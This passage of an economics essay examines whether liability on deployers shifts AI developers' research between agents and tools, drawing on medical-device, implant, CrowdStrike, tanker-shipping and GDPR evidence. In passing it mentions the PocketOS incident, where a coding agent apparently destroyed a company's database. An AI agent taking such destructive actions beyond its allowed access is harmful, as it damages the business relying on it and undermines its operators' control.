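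Tsoy finds no backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using quadratic costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The cost functions matter because they determine how the deployer reacts when the developer does less. In Tsoy's model, deployers that do their own training make up for anything the developer omits even without a regulatory requirement, so the developer already free-rides on them.

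With the earlier figures and Ab at 25, a rule requiring a total of 4 changes nothing because each deployer already reaches a total of 5. A rule requiring 7 makes each deployer raise its training from 3 to 5, while the developer stays at level 4. In the example with 80 deployers, where the developer does all the training, requiring a total of 10 would raise the developer's level from 63 to 100.

The models also differ in how the developer is paid. In the backfiring example, the developer receives a fixed share of revenue, so the specialist alone pays for the extra work. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate the developer's fee after it has finished training, and the fee comes out of what remains after the deployer's safety costs. A developer that leaves more safety work to its customers therefore earns less from them.

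This difference is enough to eliminate the backfiring, even with quadratic costs. Suppose the specialist paid a flat fee, negotiated after the developer had invested. A requirement that forced the specialist to do more than it wanted would raise the cost of each additional step. Any step the developer took on the specialist's behalf would then be worth more to the specialist, so the developer would earn a higher fee.

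Real sales resemble both arrangements. A large bank may negotiate its fee and cite its safety spending when it does. A small company usually pays the list price, and its extra precautions cost the developer money only if they lead the company to use the model less or stop buying it. The risk that developers will free-ride on deployers' safety work is therefore greater when customers are small, though neither paper tests its predictions against the behaviour of actual companies.

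### Safer agents or fewer agents

Both models explain how much safety work companies do, but neither includes a choice between building an agent and building a tool. Laufer and colleagues come closest in a fuller version of their model, where companies invest in performance as well as safety. When they simulate rules that apply only to the specialist, the developer puts all its effort into performance and leaves safety to the specialist. This changes what the developer works on, but better performance could mean a more capable tool as easily as a more capable agent.

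Tsoy's formulas can be extended to the developer's choice between building a tool and building an agent. Suppose a tool is worth 20 to each deployer before safety costs and has an Ab of 25, while an agent is worth 32 and has an Ab of 100. With the costs in the table, the deployer gains 12 from the tool and 14 from the agent. The developer receives half of this gain in either case, so it prefers to build the agent.

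If the deployers couldn't raise their own training above 3, the agent's accidents would cost each of them 20 instead of 10. They would gain only 9 from the agent, so the developer would build the tool instead. In this example, the developer builds agents only because deployers can make them safer.

The extension inherits some restrictive assumptions. Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful, but an agent that stops to ask permission is safer partly because it does less by itself. The analysis also requires the accident penalty to be small relative to the deployers' margins, so it can't show what very heavy liability would do. It covers minor errors that become steadily rarer with training and excludes catastrophic harm, which is the kind most likely to exceed a deployer's assets. One has to turn to research on other products, such as medical devices, for a model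 in which liability affects the choice between technologies.

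## Evidence from medical devices

A doctor who harms a patient may face a malpractice suit, even though separate companies designed the devices the doctor used. If a change in doctors' liability alters what those companies invent, then the liability of a technology's users can affect its developers' research. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, looked for this effect in American patent records. Their study is the closest available test of whether deployers' liability changes what AI developers research, with doctors in place of deployers and device makers in place of developers. The medical setting also includes a choice between a safer technology and a more powerful one, which the models of AI developers' behavior leave out.

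### A doctor's choice of device

In the model, which the 2016 working-paper version sets out, a device is worth this much to a doctor:

b − rL

Here b is the expected benefit to the patient and r is the risk of a bad outcome. L is the doctor's average loss from a bad outcome, allowing for the chance that the patient makes no claim. Insurance may pay the damages, but a dispute still takes up the doctor's time, causes stress and harms the doctor's reputation. Seabury and colleagues, whom Galasso and Luo cite, found that insured American physicians spend an average of about 50 months of a 40-year career with an open malpractice claim. An insured business whose agent caused harm would also have losses that no insurer covers, such as the time its managers spent on the dispute.

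Suppose a doctor already has a standard device and considers two new ones. One helps patients more but is riskier. The other is safer but helps them slightly less.

| Device | b | r | Value at L = 0.3 | Value at L = 0.5 | Value at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Better but riskier | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Safer but slightly worse | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

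The doctor prefers the riskier device to the standard one when L is 0.5, but not when L is 1. Critics of liability law complain about this "chilling effect." Liability has the opposite effect on the safer device, which the doctor prefers to the standard one when L is 1, but not when L is 0.3. Galasso and Luo call this defensive adoption, because the doctor chooses the device partly to avoid lawsuits.

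There is some evidence that doctors switch treatments in response to liability. Avraham and Schanzenbach, in work that Galasso and Luo describe, studied heart patients in states that had capped damages. After the caps, the share of patients who had an angioplasty fell by about two percentage points, and the share who had bypass surgery, which is more invasive, rose by about half a point.

The inventor of a new device can charge the doctor the difference in value between it and the standard device. The riskier device therefore sells for 0.11 when L is 0.3, for 0.05 when L is 0.5, and not at all when L is 1. In the model, research with a probability x of success costs x²/2, so the inventor chooses an x equal to the price it expects. Raising L therefore changes the inventor's research even if no one sues the inventor. An increase from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the riskier device's chance of being developed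 from 11% to 5%, although doctors would buy it in either case. An increase to 1 ends work on that device and makes the safer one worth developing, with a 5% chance of success.

If an agent resembles the riskier device and a tool the safer one, greater liability for deployers moves research toward tools. But the effect on total research depends on what deployers already use. Galasso and Luo prove that, if new ideas are spread evenly over every combination of benefit and risk, lowering liability reduces total research when the standard device has a risk above one half. This is because most new ideas are safer than such a device, and doctors value them partly as protection against lawsuits. If the standard device's risk is below one half, lowering liability could either increase or reduce total research.

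For many jobs that AI might do, the current standard is an employee working without it. An insurer whose staff often make expensive mistakes might buy an agent to reduce its liability if the agent made fewer mistakes. Liability would then encourage research on agents as well as on tools.

### What damage caps did to patents

Between 1985 and 2005, 25 American states introduced or removed caps on compensation for pain and suffering and other non-financial harm. Galasso and Luo counted medical device patents by the state in the first inventor's address and the year of application. They compared changes in these counts in states that had altered their caps with changes elsewhere. Most of the caps applied to injury claims of every kind, and there is little evidence that legislators passed them because of developments in medicine, so trends in device invention probably did not cause the caps.

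States produced about 14% fewer device patents when they had a cap. The median number of device patents in a state without a cap was 28 a year, so this is a loss of about four a year. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%. Caps had no detectable effect on patents for non-medical measuring instruments, which suggests that states with caps had not simply become less inventive.

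Medical device patents fell when doctors' liability was limited. They should have risen if liability mainly discouraged invention, so the fall implies that doctors' wish to avoid lawsuits had created more demand for new devices than it had destroyed.

The effect took years to appear. Galasso and Luo compared each state that adopted a cap with a weighted mix of states that never had one. In the six adopting states with the most device patents, patenting fell by 22 to 52 patents a year relative to the comparison, and the gap became substantial only after five or six years. In the ten smaller states, the average fall was about one patent a year. Texas and Ohio abolished caps during the period, and their patenting rose by 48 and 63 patents a year. AI developers work on a much shorter cycle than device makers, but businesses have used agents so briefly that even a lag of two or three years would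 make it too early to see much effect on research.

Caps on damages mattered most where lawsuits were common. In surgery and orthopaedics, where about one doctor in five faces a claim each year, patents fell by about 17%. Galasso and Luo found no significant change in dentistry and optics, where fewer than 3% of practitioners face a claim each year. If the same pattern holds for AI, pressure on developers would come mainly from deployers in fields where claims are frequent. A hospital or a lender might put pressure on developers, but a company that uses an agent to file its own documents probably would not.

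Galasso and Luo also sorted the patents by how often later patents cited them, a common measure of an invention's value. Caps had no significant effect on the most cited fifth or the least cited fifth; the decline was among the patents in between. A possible explanation from the model is that doctors reject poor devices whatever the law, while among the best devices, a cap makes risky ones more profitable and safe ones less profitable, and these effects roughly cancel out.

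If that explanation is right, caps led companies to develop different top devices, but not more or fewer of them. This would be a change in research direction, but Galasso and Luo inferred it from their model. They did not classify the patents by how risky the devices were, so the patent counts cannot confirm it.

### Manufacturers or doctors?

Galasso and Luo found that liability caps in other states had no significant effect on a state's patents, apart from a weak effect when the other state was within 500 kilometres. They therefore found little sign that liability affected research through the price of devices. If it had, a cap in Texas should have affected research by a manufacturer in Minnesota that sells to Texan surgeons.

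Part of the reason is that some doctors invent devices. About 19% of the device patents listed a doctor as an inventor. Between 1990 and 1996, patenting that involved doctors was about 35% lower under a cap. Other patenting was about 19% lower, but that difference could be due to chance.

This makes the study weaker evidence about AI developers. A surgeon who invents a safer clamp after being threatened with a lawsuit is responding to the surgeon's own liability, and no cost has passed back to a supplier. The nearest equivalent in AI is a deployer that builds its own system, such as a bank whose engineers train a model to detect fraud. Inventors who live near the doctors may also hear about their worries sooner than a distant manufacturer does. A developer that sells to businesses worldwide has neither the user's own liability nor this local contact.

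However, the method would miss much of the response from distant manufacturers, because it removes any change that affects every state equally in a given year. A manufacturer that sells nationwide would respond to the average law across its customers' states. If manufacturers in every state did this, patents would fall everywhere at once and the comparison would not detect the decline. The study is therefore good evidence that users' liability affects the inventors closest to them, but poor evidence either way about companies that supply a national market.

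### DuPont and the jaw implants

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied lawsuits against a company two steps up the supply chain. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants, which it made with a polymer from the chemicals company DuPont. Surgeons liked the implants at first, but after several years they found that the implants were breaking up and patients were losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and patients sued DuPont.

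According to the 2019 version of the study, 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 lawsuits. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned only a few thousand dollars from jaw implants. Although the law did not make DuPont liable for Vitek's implants, DuPont was the only defendant left with money. It won every case that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

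In January 1993, DuPont wrote to its customers about the "unpredictable and excessive costs of doing business" with implant makers, in a letter that Galasso and Luo reprint in an online appendix. DuPont said it would stop supplying materials for permanent implants within about a year, and would supply materials for temporary implants only under a contract with specific requirements for managing the risk. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had already stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of those that remained demanded indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance and assets to honour them.

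Galasso and Luo then compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw implants and breast implants, which had also led to mass litigation, to see the effect on products that had not themselves failed. From 1990 onward, there were about 36% fewer implant patents than if implant patenting had kept pace with patenting for other devices. Applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for high-risk implants fell by about half.

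Several findings point to the shortage of materials as the cause of this decline, though patients' fear of implants might have caused some of it. Hospital records show no significant fall in implant operations. Patents by American companies fell more than patents by foreign companies, which could buy from suppliers that had few assets in the United States and so had less to fear from American lawsuits. A business that a large AI developer refused to serve might likewise turn to a small or foreign developer that victims would find hard to sue.

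There is no sign of such a decline in the suppliers' own research. Patents for the polymers used in implants did not fall significantly compared with patents for other chemicals, and neither did DuPont's patents for those polymers. The overall result makes a fall of more than about a fifth unlikely. The DuPont result is much less informative, because the company held so few of these patents that even a fall of half could have been due to chance.

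### Why the supplier's research survived

Suppliers' revenue from implant polymers was only 0.005% of their revenue from other industries. Galasso and Luo use a model to show why this small share matters. A supplier develops a new material and sells it to implant makers and to other industries, whose combined demand is θ times that of the implant makers. The supplier expects a liability cost of l for each unit it sells to an implant maker. After paying their own development costs, the most that implant makers would pay for a unit ranges from 0 to 1.

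The supplier earns the most by charging implant makers (1 + l)/2. Without liability, the price is 0.5, half of the implant makers buy, and the supplier earns 0.25. If l is 0.5, the price rises to 0.75, only a quarter of them buy, and the supplier earns 0.0625. Once l reaches 1, no implant maker will pay enough to cover the liability, and the supplier leaves the market.

A θ of 20,000 matches the real share of 0.005%. The supplier then earns 5,000 from other industries, so losing the whole implant market reduces its profit by only 0.25. It will keep developing new materials unless they were barely worth the cost before the loss. Without materials, the implant makers stop innovating altogether.

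In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempts suppliers of raw materials from liability for implants if the materials are sound and the suppliers take no part in designing, testing or making the implants. Implant patents by American companies caught up again within four or five years. Galasso and Luo treat this as only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, because implant makers had also been finding new materials and offering suppliers better indemnities.

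The case shows a risk of making suppliers pay when their customers cannot. Hay and Spier's argument for doing so, which concerns manufacturers and users, works best when the supplier can identify dangerous customers and charge them more. DuPont could not do this cheaply. It knew little about how each customer designed its implants, and customers could have bought the same polymer from wholesalers if DuPont had raised their prices. Leaving the market was easier, but it deprived both safe and dangerous implant makers of materials.

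### When victims sue the manufacturer

Lawsuits against device makers correspond to lawsuits against an AI developer that sells its own agents. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced mass litigation, totaling more than 215,000 individual cases.

During the litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, the defendant was about 40% less likely each year to apply to sell a new product in the same category. Other companies in the category also introduced fewer products, though the effect was smaller. The decline did not spread to other categories, even technically similar ones, and new products returned to their earlier rate about two years after the litigation ended. The companies' patenting did not slow.

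So the lawsuits delayed products without reducing research. One likely reason for the delays is that defence lawyers advise caution about redesigning a product during litigation, because a plaintiff's lawyers may present the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. An AI developer given the same advice might have to choose between fixing an agent's fault quickly and protecting its position in court.

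The litigation does seem to have made devices safer. Products that companies introduced during or after it were less likely to be involved in deaths and injuries, and the companies filed more safety-related patents. Direct liability led manufacturers to take more care, as its supporters hope it will. Galasso and Luo also found no sign that defendants permanently abandoned the categories in which they had been sued.

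A 2008 Supreme Court decision, *Riegel v. Medtronic*, shielded devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from lawsuits under state law, and litigation over such devices fell. In their study of damage caps, Galasso and Luo argued that the caps affected manufacturers only through doctors, partly because federal law already protected manufacturers from state claims. But the extent of that protection was uncertain until 2008, three years after their data end, so some of the 14% fall in patents may have come from the manufacturers' own reduced liability. However, many of the devices that doctors buy defensively, such as monitors, are unlikely to injure anyone, so their makers are unlikely to be sued.

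The 2024 study also shows that litigation depends heavily on whether victims can find out what happened. From 1999 to 2019 the FDA ran a reporting programme that kept 5.8 million reports of device problems out of its public database. Reports made litigation more likely when they were public, but not when they were hidden. Deployers that keep their agents' failures secret may likewise face few claims.

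### Scanners after the radiation accidents

In October 2009 Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had made a mistake when it changed the settings on its CT scanner, a machine that combines X-ray images from different angles. The FDA found further cases at other hospitals, involving scanners made by GE and Toshiba, but concluded that neither manufacturer had broken its rules. The courts also cleared the manufacturers, according to *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, a Brookings article in which Galasso and Luo apply their research to AI. The hospital was in effect the deployer, and the manufacturers were the developers.

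The manufacturers changed their research anyway. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2021) compared patents for controlling or reducing radiation with other patents for the same types of device. In the 2019 working paper, the radiation-safety patents rose by about 110% after the accidents. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the figure comes from only eight patent categories, with 234 patents in eleven years. Applications to sell new radiation-based diagnostic devices also rose, by about 30% compared with other devices.

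Customers seem to have driven the change. After newspapers reported the accidents, doctors ordered fewer high-radiation scans, and hospitals became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners. Some new features were simple, such as an alert when the dose passed a set level. But the major manufacturers also invested heavily in a method of constructing images that the industry had abandoned long before. It was slower and initially produced worse images, but it could reduce the dose by up to 80% or 90%.

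This is stronger evidence of a change in research direction than the damage-cap study provides, because Galasso and Luo identified the safety technologies themselves. But it is weaker evidence about liability, because the legal rules had not changed and publicity may have worried hospitals more than the prospect of paying damages did. An unreported AI accident would not put the pressure of publicity on a developer, even if the deployer had to compensate the victim.

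A hospital worried about radiation could have used ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging more, since they don't expose patients to it. But patents and new products for these alternatives rose by only about 10%, and the increase in products could have been due to chance. Galasso and Luo infer that making radiation devices safer was more profitable than developing substitutes for them. If AI developers respond to accidents in the same way, they will put most of their extra effort into safer agents and only a little into tools.

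### Which of these companies is an AI developer?

In the PocketOS incident, Anthropic, which supplied the model, was in DuPont's position. Cursor, which built the agent, was in Vitek's, and PocketOS was in the surgeon's. But a developer that sells a finished agent directly to businesses is more like Vitek or a scanner manufacturer. The same developer may both supply models to other companies and sell finished agents.

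The comparison with DuPont suggests that suing the supplier of a model would hurt the companies that build agents on it without stopping the supplier's own research. In the Brookings article, Galasso and Luo expect many providers of data and software for AI to be general-purpose suppliers. They warn that such companies may refuse to supply risky but valuable applications if they are uncertain about their liability. Such a refusal is most plausible when the application brings in very little of the supplier's revenue, as implants did for DuPont.

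The model of the implant market can be adapted to a developer that depends on agents. Suppose that agents and tools are equally large markets, each worth 0.25 to the developer without liability, and that a new language model for use in both costs 0.4 to develop. The developer earns 0.5, so it develops the model. If each agent sold carries an expected liability of 0.5, the developer earns only 0.0625 from agents. Its total falls to 0.3125, less than the new model costs, so it cancels the research. The same liability would have made no difference to DuPont, which had 5,000 coming from other industries.

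Dependence on agents therefore makes a developer's research more sensitive to liability. It does not make the developer leave the market sooner, because in the model any supplier keeps selling until l reaches 1, regardless of the size of its other business. In practice, a dependent developer would probably stay in the market longer than DuPont did. Staying in a risky market means paying to vet customers, negotiate contracts and fight lawsuits. DuPont could not have recovered those costs from sales of a few thousand dollars, but a developer that earned much of its revenue from agents could. It would also have more reason than DuPont to spend money making the product safer.

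Even so, the cancelled research in this example would have served tools as well as agents, so losing it does not shift the developer's research toward tools. Liability has a more selective effect on research that only agents need, such as training a model to work for hours without supervision. If that research cost 0.1, it would be worth doing when agents earned 0.25 but not when they earned 0.0625, no matter how much the developer earned elsewhere. The polymer patents provide little evidence about this kind of research, because the materials in the study included silicone and polyvinyl chloride (PVC), which are used throughout industry, and their suppliers probably had few projects that served implants alone.

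A developer also has more influence over an agent than DuPont had over an implant. DuPont sold a plastic and told implant makers to rely on their own medical judgment, whereas a developer trains its model to make plans and operate software. The 1998 Act protected suppliers on the ground that they had no part in designing the implants, but a developer usually does have a part in designing the agent.

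A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also refuse particular uses while still selling agents for others. DuPont did something similar when it stopped supplying materials for permanent implants but kept selling them for temporary ones under stricter contracts. A developer might let agents write software under its standard terms but require a special contract before they could move money or prescribe drugs. Deployers would then use fewer agents in the most dangerous jobs, but the developer's research might not change.

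## Evidence from software, shipping, privacy law and fuel prices

AI developers sell access to their models on much the same terms as vendors sell business software, and software failures have usually cost customers far more than vendors. When hackers exploit a flaw in a program, the business using it loses sales and pays for the investigation and any claims from its own customers. The vendor's contract normally excludes or limits what that business can recover.

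The Biden administration argued in its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) that the market did too little to penalise vendors of insecure software, partly because large vendors could use their bargaining power to disclaim liability. It wanted responsibility to fall on the companies best able to prevent a failure, rather than on users or the volunteers who write open-source code. It proposed a law that would stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, while protecting companies that followed recognised security practices.

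Congress passed no such law before the Biden administration left office in January 2025. That month, President Biden ordered new rules requiring companies that sell software to the government to submit evidence of how securely they had developed it. President Trump dropped that requirement in June. But in September 2026, Bessent told Congress that the creators of AI should be liable for what they build, which is close to what the Biden administration had said about software.

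### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to Falcon, a program that protects computers from attack. More than 8 million Windows computers crashed, according to the Australian outlet 2LT. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Its alleged out-of-pocket losses were about $500 million, according to Chiem (2025), *Ga. Judge Trims Delta's IT Outage Suit Against CrowdStrike*.

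The US Department of Transportation also investigated why Delta had taken longer than its rivals to recover (Fortune, 2024), but has since closed the investigation, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice. CrowdStrike replied that its own chief executive had contacted Bastian to offer help and had heard nothing back.

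Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of the case go ahead, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta claims that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. Ellerbe held that this allegation, together with the CrowdStrike president's public admission that the company had done something "horribly wrong", was enough to state a claim for gross negligence, or extreme carelessness. She applied the "indulgent standards" of an early stage in the case, as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, so Delta still has to prove its allegations.

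Gross negligence matters because courts often refuse to let a contract shield a company from liability for it. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the court either to find Delta's case weak or to limit damages to a few million dollars. If the limit were $5 million, CrowdStrike would pay 1% of the claimed loss. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame the length of Delta's disruption on the airline's outdated systems and its refusal to accept help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. If a court agreed, Delta might have to bear part of the loss even without a limit on damages.

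United Airlines may have done better. Its cyber insurer told a federal court in Illinois that third parties had already compensated the airline in full for the outage, so the insurer owed it nothing, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. If CrowdStrike was one of those third parties, it bore some of its customer's loss through a private settlement. But the insurer has an interest in showing that United has nothing left to claim.

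CrowdStrike and Microsoft began changing their products long before Ellerbe's ruling. CrowdStrike, which had been sending this type of update to all its customers at once, introduced staged releases and more testing, and let customers choose when to receive updates. Microsoft began redesigning Windows so that security software could run outside the kernel, the core of the operating system. A fault in a program running inside the kernel can crash the whole machine.

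The threat of losing customers probably did more to bring about CrowdStrike's redesign than the threat of damages. After the outage, CrowdStrike offered customers extra products and more flexible terms, which reduced its revenue somewhat, and it reported keeping about 97% of its existing subscription revenue. Delta's losses had little to do with the redesign, since CrowdStrike would have faced the same anxious customers if Delta had never sued. A less public failure might not have led to a redesign.

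These changes made the vendors more careful but didn't change the kind of product they sold. Security software outside the kernel does the same job with less power to cause damage. Restricting the files and passwords an AI agent can reach would be a similar change, and might have saved PocketOS's database.

### Moving the danger to small companies

A company that fears liability can also leave dangerous work to a company with fewer assets to lose. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied industries in which workers might fall ill many years after exposure to a hazardous substance. The delay gives a company time to move its assets out of reach before the claims arrive. Ringleb and Wiggins analysed how many small firms entered each sector of the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when employers' potential liability rose sharply.

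According to *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997), they measured how hazardous an industry was by how often its workers encountered proven or suspected carcinogens. After liability rose, small firms entered the more hazardous industries at significantly higher rates. They estimated that companies' attempts to escape liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about a fifth, a figure quoted in *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks, 2002).

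Ringleb and Wiggins suggest that large companies gave up the most dangerous steps of production and bought the output from small specialists. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found more direct support in the same data. In industries with greater exposure to hazardous materials, companies were less likely to carry out successive stages of production themselves.

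But small firms could multiply even if large companies never set them up or hired them. Van 't Veld and colleagues show that liability gives small firms a cost advantage over equally efficient large ones. A small firm goes bankrupt after a serious accident and leaves part of the bill unpaid, so it can charge less than a large firm that expects to pay in full. The large firm then loses business to its smaller competitors.

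In the model, the advantage reverses when a firm twice the size has at most half the accident rate per unit of output for the same safety spending per unit. The larger firm then has no more accidents in total than the smaller one, and it can spread the cost of each over twice the output. AI may well meet this condition, because a developer can improve every copy of a model by training it once. A business that has a human reviewer supervise each agent gains much less from size.

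*Growing Out of Trouble?*, a later study of the liability that arises when scientists identify new carcinogens in the workplace, found that companies, especially those with weak balance sheets, tended to respond by buying large, unrelated businesses. Simple risk-shifting would predict that companies with weak balance sheets shed assets instead. An acquisition can leave a company with more money to pay its victims.

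If a deployer handed its agents over to a contractor with little money, the developer would sell the same model to the contractor, which would have less reason to demand safety. The developer's sales might not fall. But Ringleb and Wiggins measured which firms did hazardous work, so their result doesn't show whether industry also found safer ways of doing it.

### Oil companies after the *Exxon Valdez*

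In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the federal liability of tanker owners and operators and allowed states to impose more. Of the 23 coastal states with their own laws, 20 did not limit a company's liability. Shipping companies and their lobbyists predicted that responsible carriers would leave American waters to owners of old ships who could not pay for a spill.

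Brooks found that the large oil companies did more of their own shipping instead. The roughly 20 companies in his group carried 28.8% of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States in 1989, 62.2% in 1990 and 66.7% in 1996. The tonnage they carried more than doubled in 1990, though it later declined with the market. In Britain, which had no comparable change in the law, the large companies' domestic crude shipments rose by only 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year.

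A numerical example from Brooks shows why more liability can have this effect. Suppose a company can run a hazardous activity itself or hire a contractor with only 500 in assets. An accident causes 1,000 in damage. Spending 2 on care leaves a 2% chance of an accident, and spending 10 lowers it to 1%. The activity is worth 100 if there is no accident and 0 if there is one.

If the company did the work itself, it would take great care and expect to earn 79. The contractor would take little care, because it cannot lose more than it has, and the two businesses would together expect to earn 86. If nobody can make the company pay what the contractor cannot, the company hires the contractor. But if the company has a 60% chance of having to cover the shortfall, hiring the contractor is worth 80, only slightly better than doing the work itself.

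If the damage doubles to 2,000, the company expects to earn 69 by doing the work itself and 68 by hiring the contractor. It does the work itself because it would expect to pay for most of the extra damage, and the contractor's carelessness makes an accident more likely. If the company did not risk having to cover the shortfall, doubling the damage would have made the contractor more attractive. Higher liability can therefore lead a large company to take back dangerous work, provided it expects to pay for its contractor's accidents.

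The oil companies had several reasons to expect that. The federal act did not make cargo owners liable, but some states did. A court could also hold a company responsible for a contractor that the company controlled, and in one case against Standard Oil, much of the evidence of control was that the company had given the contractor safety manuals. Some refiners tried to avoid liability by not taking ownership of the oil until it arrived, and a Texan trader offered to own it during the voyage for 10 cents a barrel. But a New York court held a broker liable for a spill of oil that the broker did not own at the time. Even without legal liability, an oil company could lose customers if people knew that the spilled oil was its own.

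A George Washington University dissertation, *An Investigation of Liability and the Oil Tanker Market*, supports this explanation by comparing states. Tankers owned by the major oil companies were more likely than other tankers to call at ports where the law extended liability to cargo owners. The comparison is useful because Brooks's national figures can't separate the effect of larger damages from the effect of making more companies liable for them.

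Other evidence suggests that shipowners did try to put their assets out of reach. Van ’t Veld and colleagues cite figures showing that single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Part of that increase probably came before the 1990 act, and the figures include tankers bringing oil from abroad, whereas Brooks studied domestic shipments. The large oil companies also moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unrelated names. Brooks counts these subsidiaries as part of the parent, so an oil company could bring shipping under its own control and still hope to protect its other assets.

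The sudden jump in 1990 also calls for some caution. The large companies' share of the American tanker fleet stayed at about 30% until 1991 and reached 42% only in 1996. Brooks attributes the delay to the cost of changing a fleet, but the companies must have carried the extra oil in 1990 mostly on ships they did not own. The rise in fleet share was more gradual, so it is perhaps easier to believe, although it came mainly from independent owners withdrawing ships.

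Shipping did become safer. Brooks's figures imply that tankers and tank barges spilled an average of 3.8 million gallons a year from 1980 to 1988, and 0.8 million from 1991 to 1996. Oil companies that still hired independent ships began inspecting them closely. But the clearest change in technology was the double hull, which the 1990 act directly required tankers to have by 2010, so liability can't explain all of the improvement.

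If AI developers behaved like the oil companies, those that expected to pay for their customers' accidents would run more agents themselves. A developer might stop licensing its model to small firms that handle insurance claims and instead offer to process the claims on its own servers, with its own safeguards. Victims could then sue a company able to pay, and the developer would have a strong reason to make the agent safe, but it would also be more committed to agents than before.

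### Websites and their technology vendors

Websites buy much of their technology from vendors that place advertisements, count visitors or host videos, and these vendors often process visitors' personal data. The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on May 25, 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. A website that shared data with a careless vendor then risked a fine, much as a deployer risks a claim over an agent that another company developed. However, the GDPR also applied to vendors directly.

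In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked more than 27,000 leading websites through 2018. They visited each site while appearing to browse from France and recorded which vendors' systems the browser contacted. A week after enforcement began, websites had cut their vendor connections by 15%, with three-quarters of that drop coming within two days of the deadline. Use of advertising vendors fell by 24%.

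This is much faster than the response to damage caps, which took five or six years to show up in medical device patents. Dropping a vendor can be as simple as removing code from a web page. A business can likewise switch off an AI agent quickly if its staff can still do the job. Vendors lost business before any regulator had fined a website, so their customers' fear of liability was enough to affect them.

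Websites were more likely to keep the leading vendors, and the concentration of the vendor market rose by 17%. The increase came from Google and Facebook, whose shares grew relative to those of other vendors. Concentration rose whether or not a website asked visitors for consent, which suggests that websites made these choices for their own reasons. Johnson and colleagues propose that businesses may prefer large vendors because they have better products or are better at complying with the law.

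Deployers worried about liability could favour the largest AI developers for the same reasons. A hospital might keep an agent from a well-known company and cancel one from a start-up, even if the start-up's agent was safer. Liability would then put the most pressure on small developers and might increase the leaders' market share. The leading developers, whose research matters most, would have less reason to change what they research.

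By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their pre-GDPR levels. In advertising, however, websites still used 6% fewer vendors than before the GDPR, and the market remained 6.3% more concentrated. Even where vendor use had recovered, the GDPR may still have been reducing it, because websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade and might have added more without the law.

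Weak enforcement probably helped the vendors recover. Regulators criticised the industry but fined nobody in it until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that the price of an online advertisement falls by half without the cookies that identify visitors. A website that depended on advertising was therefore certain to lose a lot of revenue if it dropped its vendors, but might never be fined if it kept them. A business with a profitable agent would face a similar choice if nobody sued over agents for two years.

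Use of privacy-related vendors, whose products help websites comply, also more than doubled, although these products explain less than 2% of the recovery in vendor use. Liability for AI agents might create a similar market for software that monitors agents and records what they do. Johnson and colleagues did not examine whether vendors changed their research, but such a market would reward work on controlling agents at least as much as work on replacing them with tools.

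### Fuel prices and car makers' research

Drivers pay for fuel, so higher fuel prices affect car makers only through the cars people buy. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) examined whether this was enough to redirect the industry's research. They counted patents for "clean" technologies, such as electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, separately from "dirty" patents for internal combustion engines.

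Fuel taxes differ between countries, and each company sells in a different mix of countries. Aghion and colleagues therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each company, giving more weight to countries where it had sought patents in the past, because those patents suggested where it expected to sell. A Japanese company that sells mainly in Europe, for example, counts as exposed to European prices. This method allowed them to detect a response to distant customers, which the study of damage caps could easily miss.

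A 10% higher fuel price was associated with roughly 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. A company with 20 clean patents and 100 dirty ones a year would therefore move to about 22 and 94. Its research would shift toward clean technology, but about four-fifths of its patents would still concern combustion engines. The fuel-price result is the best evidence from these industries that a cost borne by users can change what producers try to invent.

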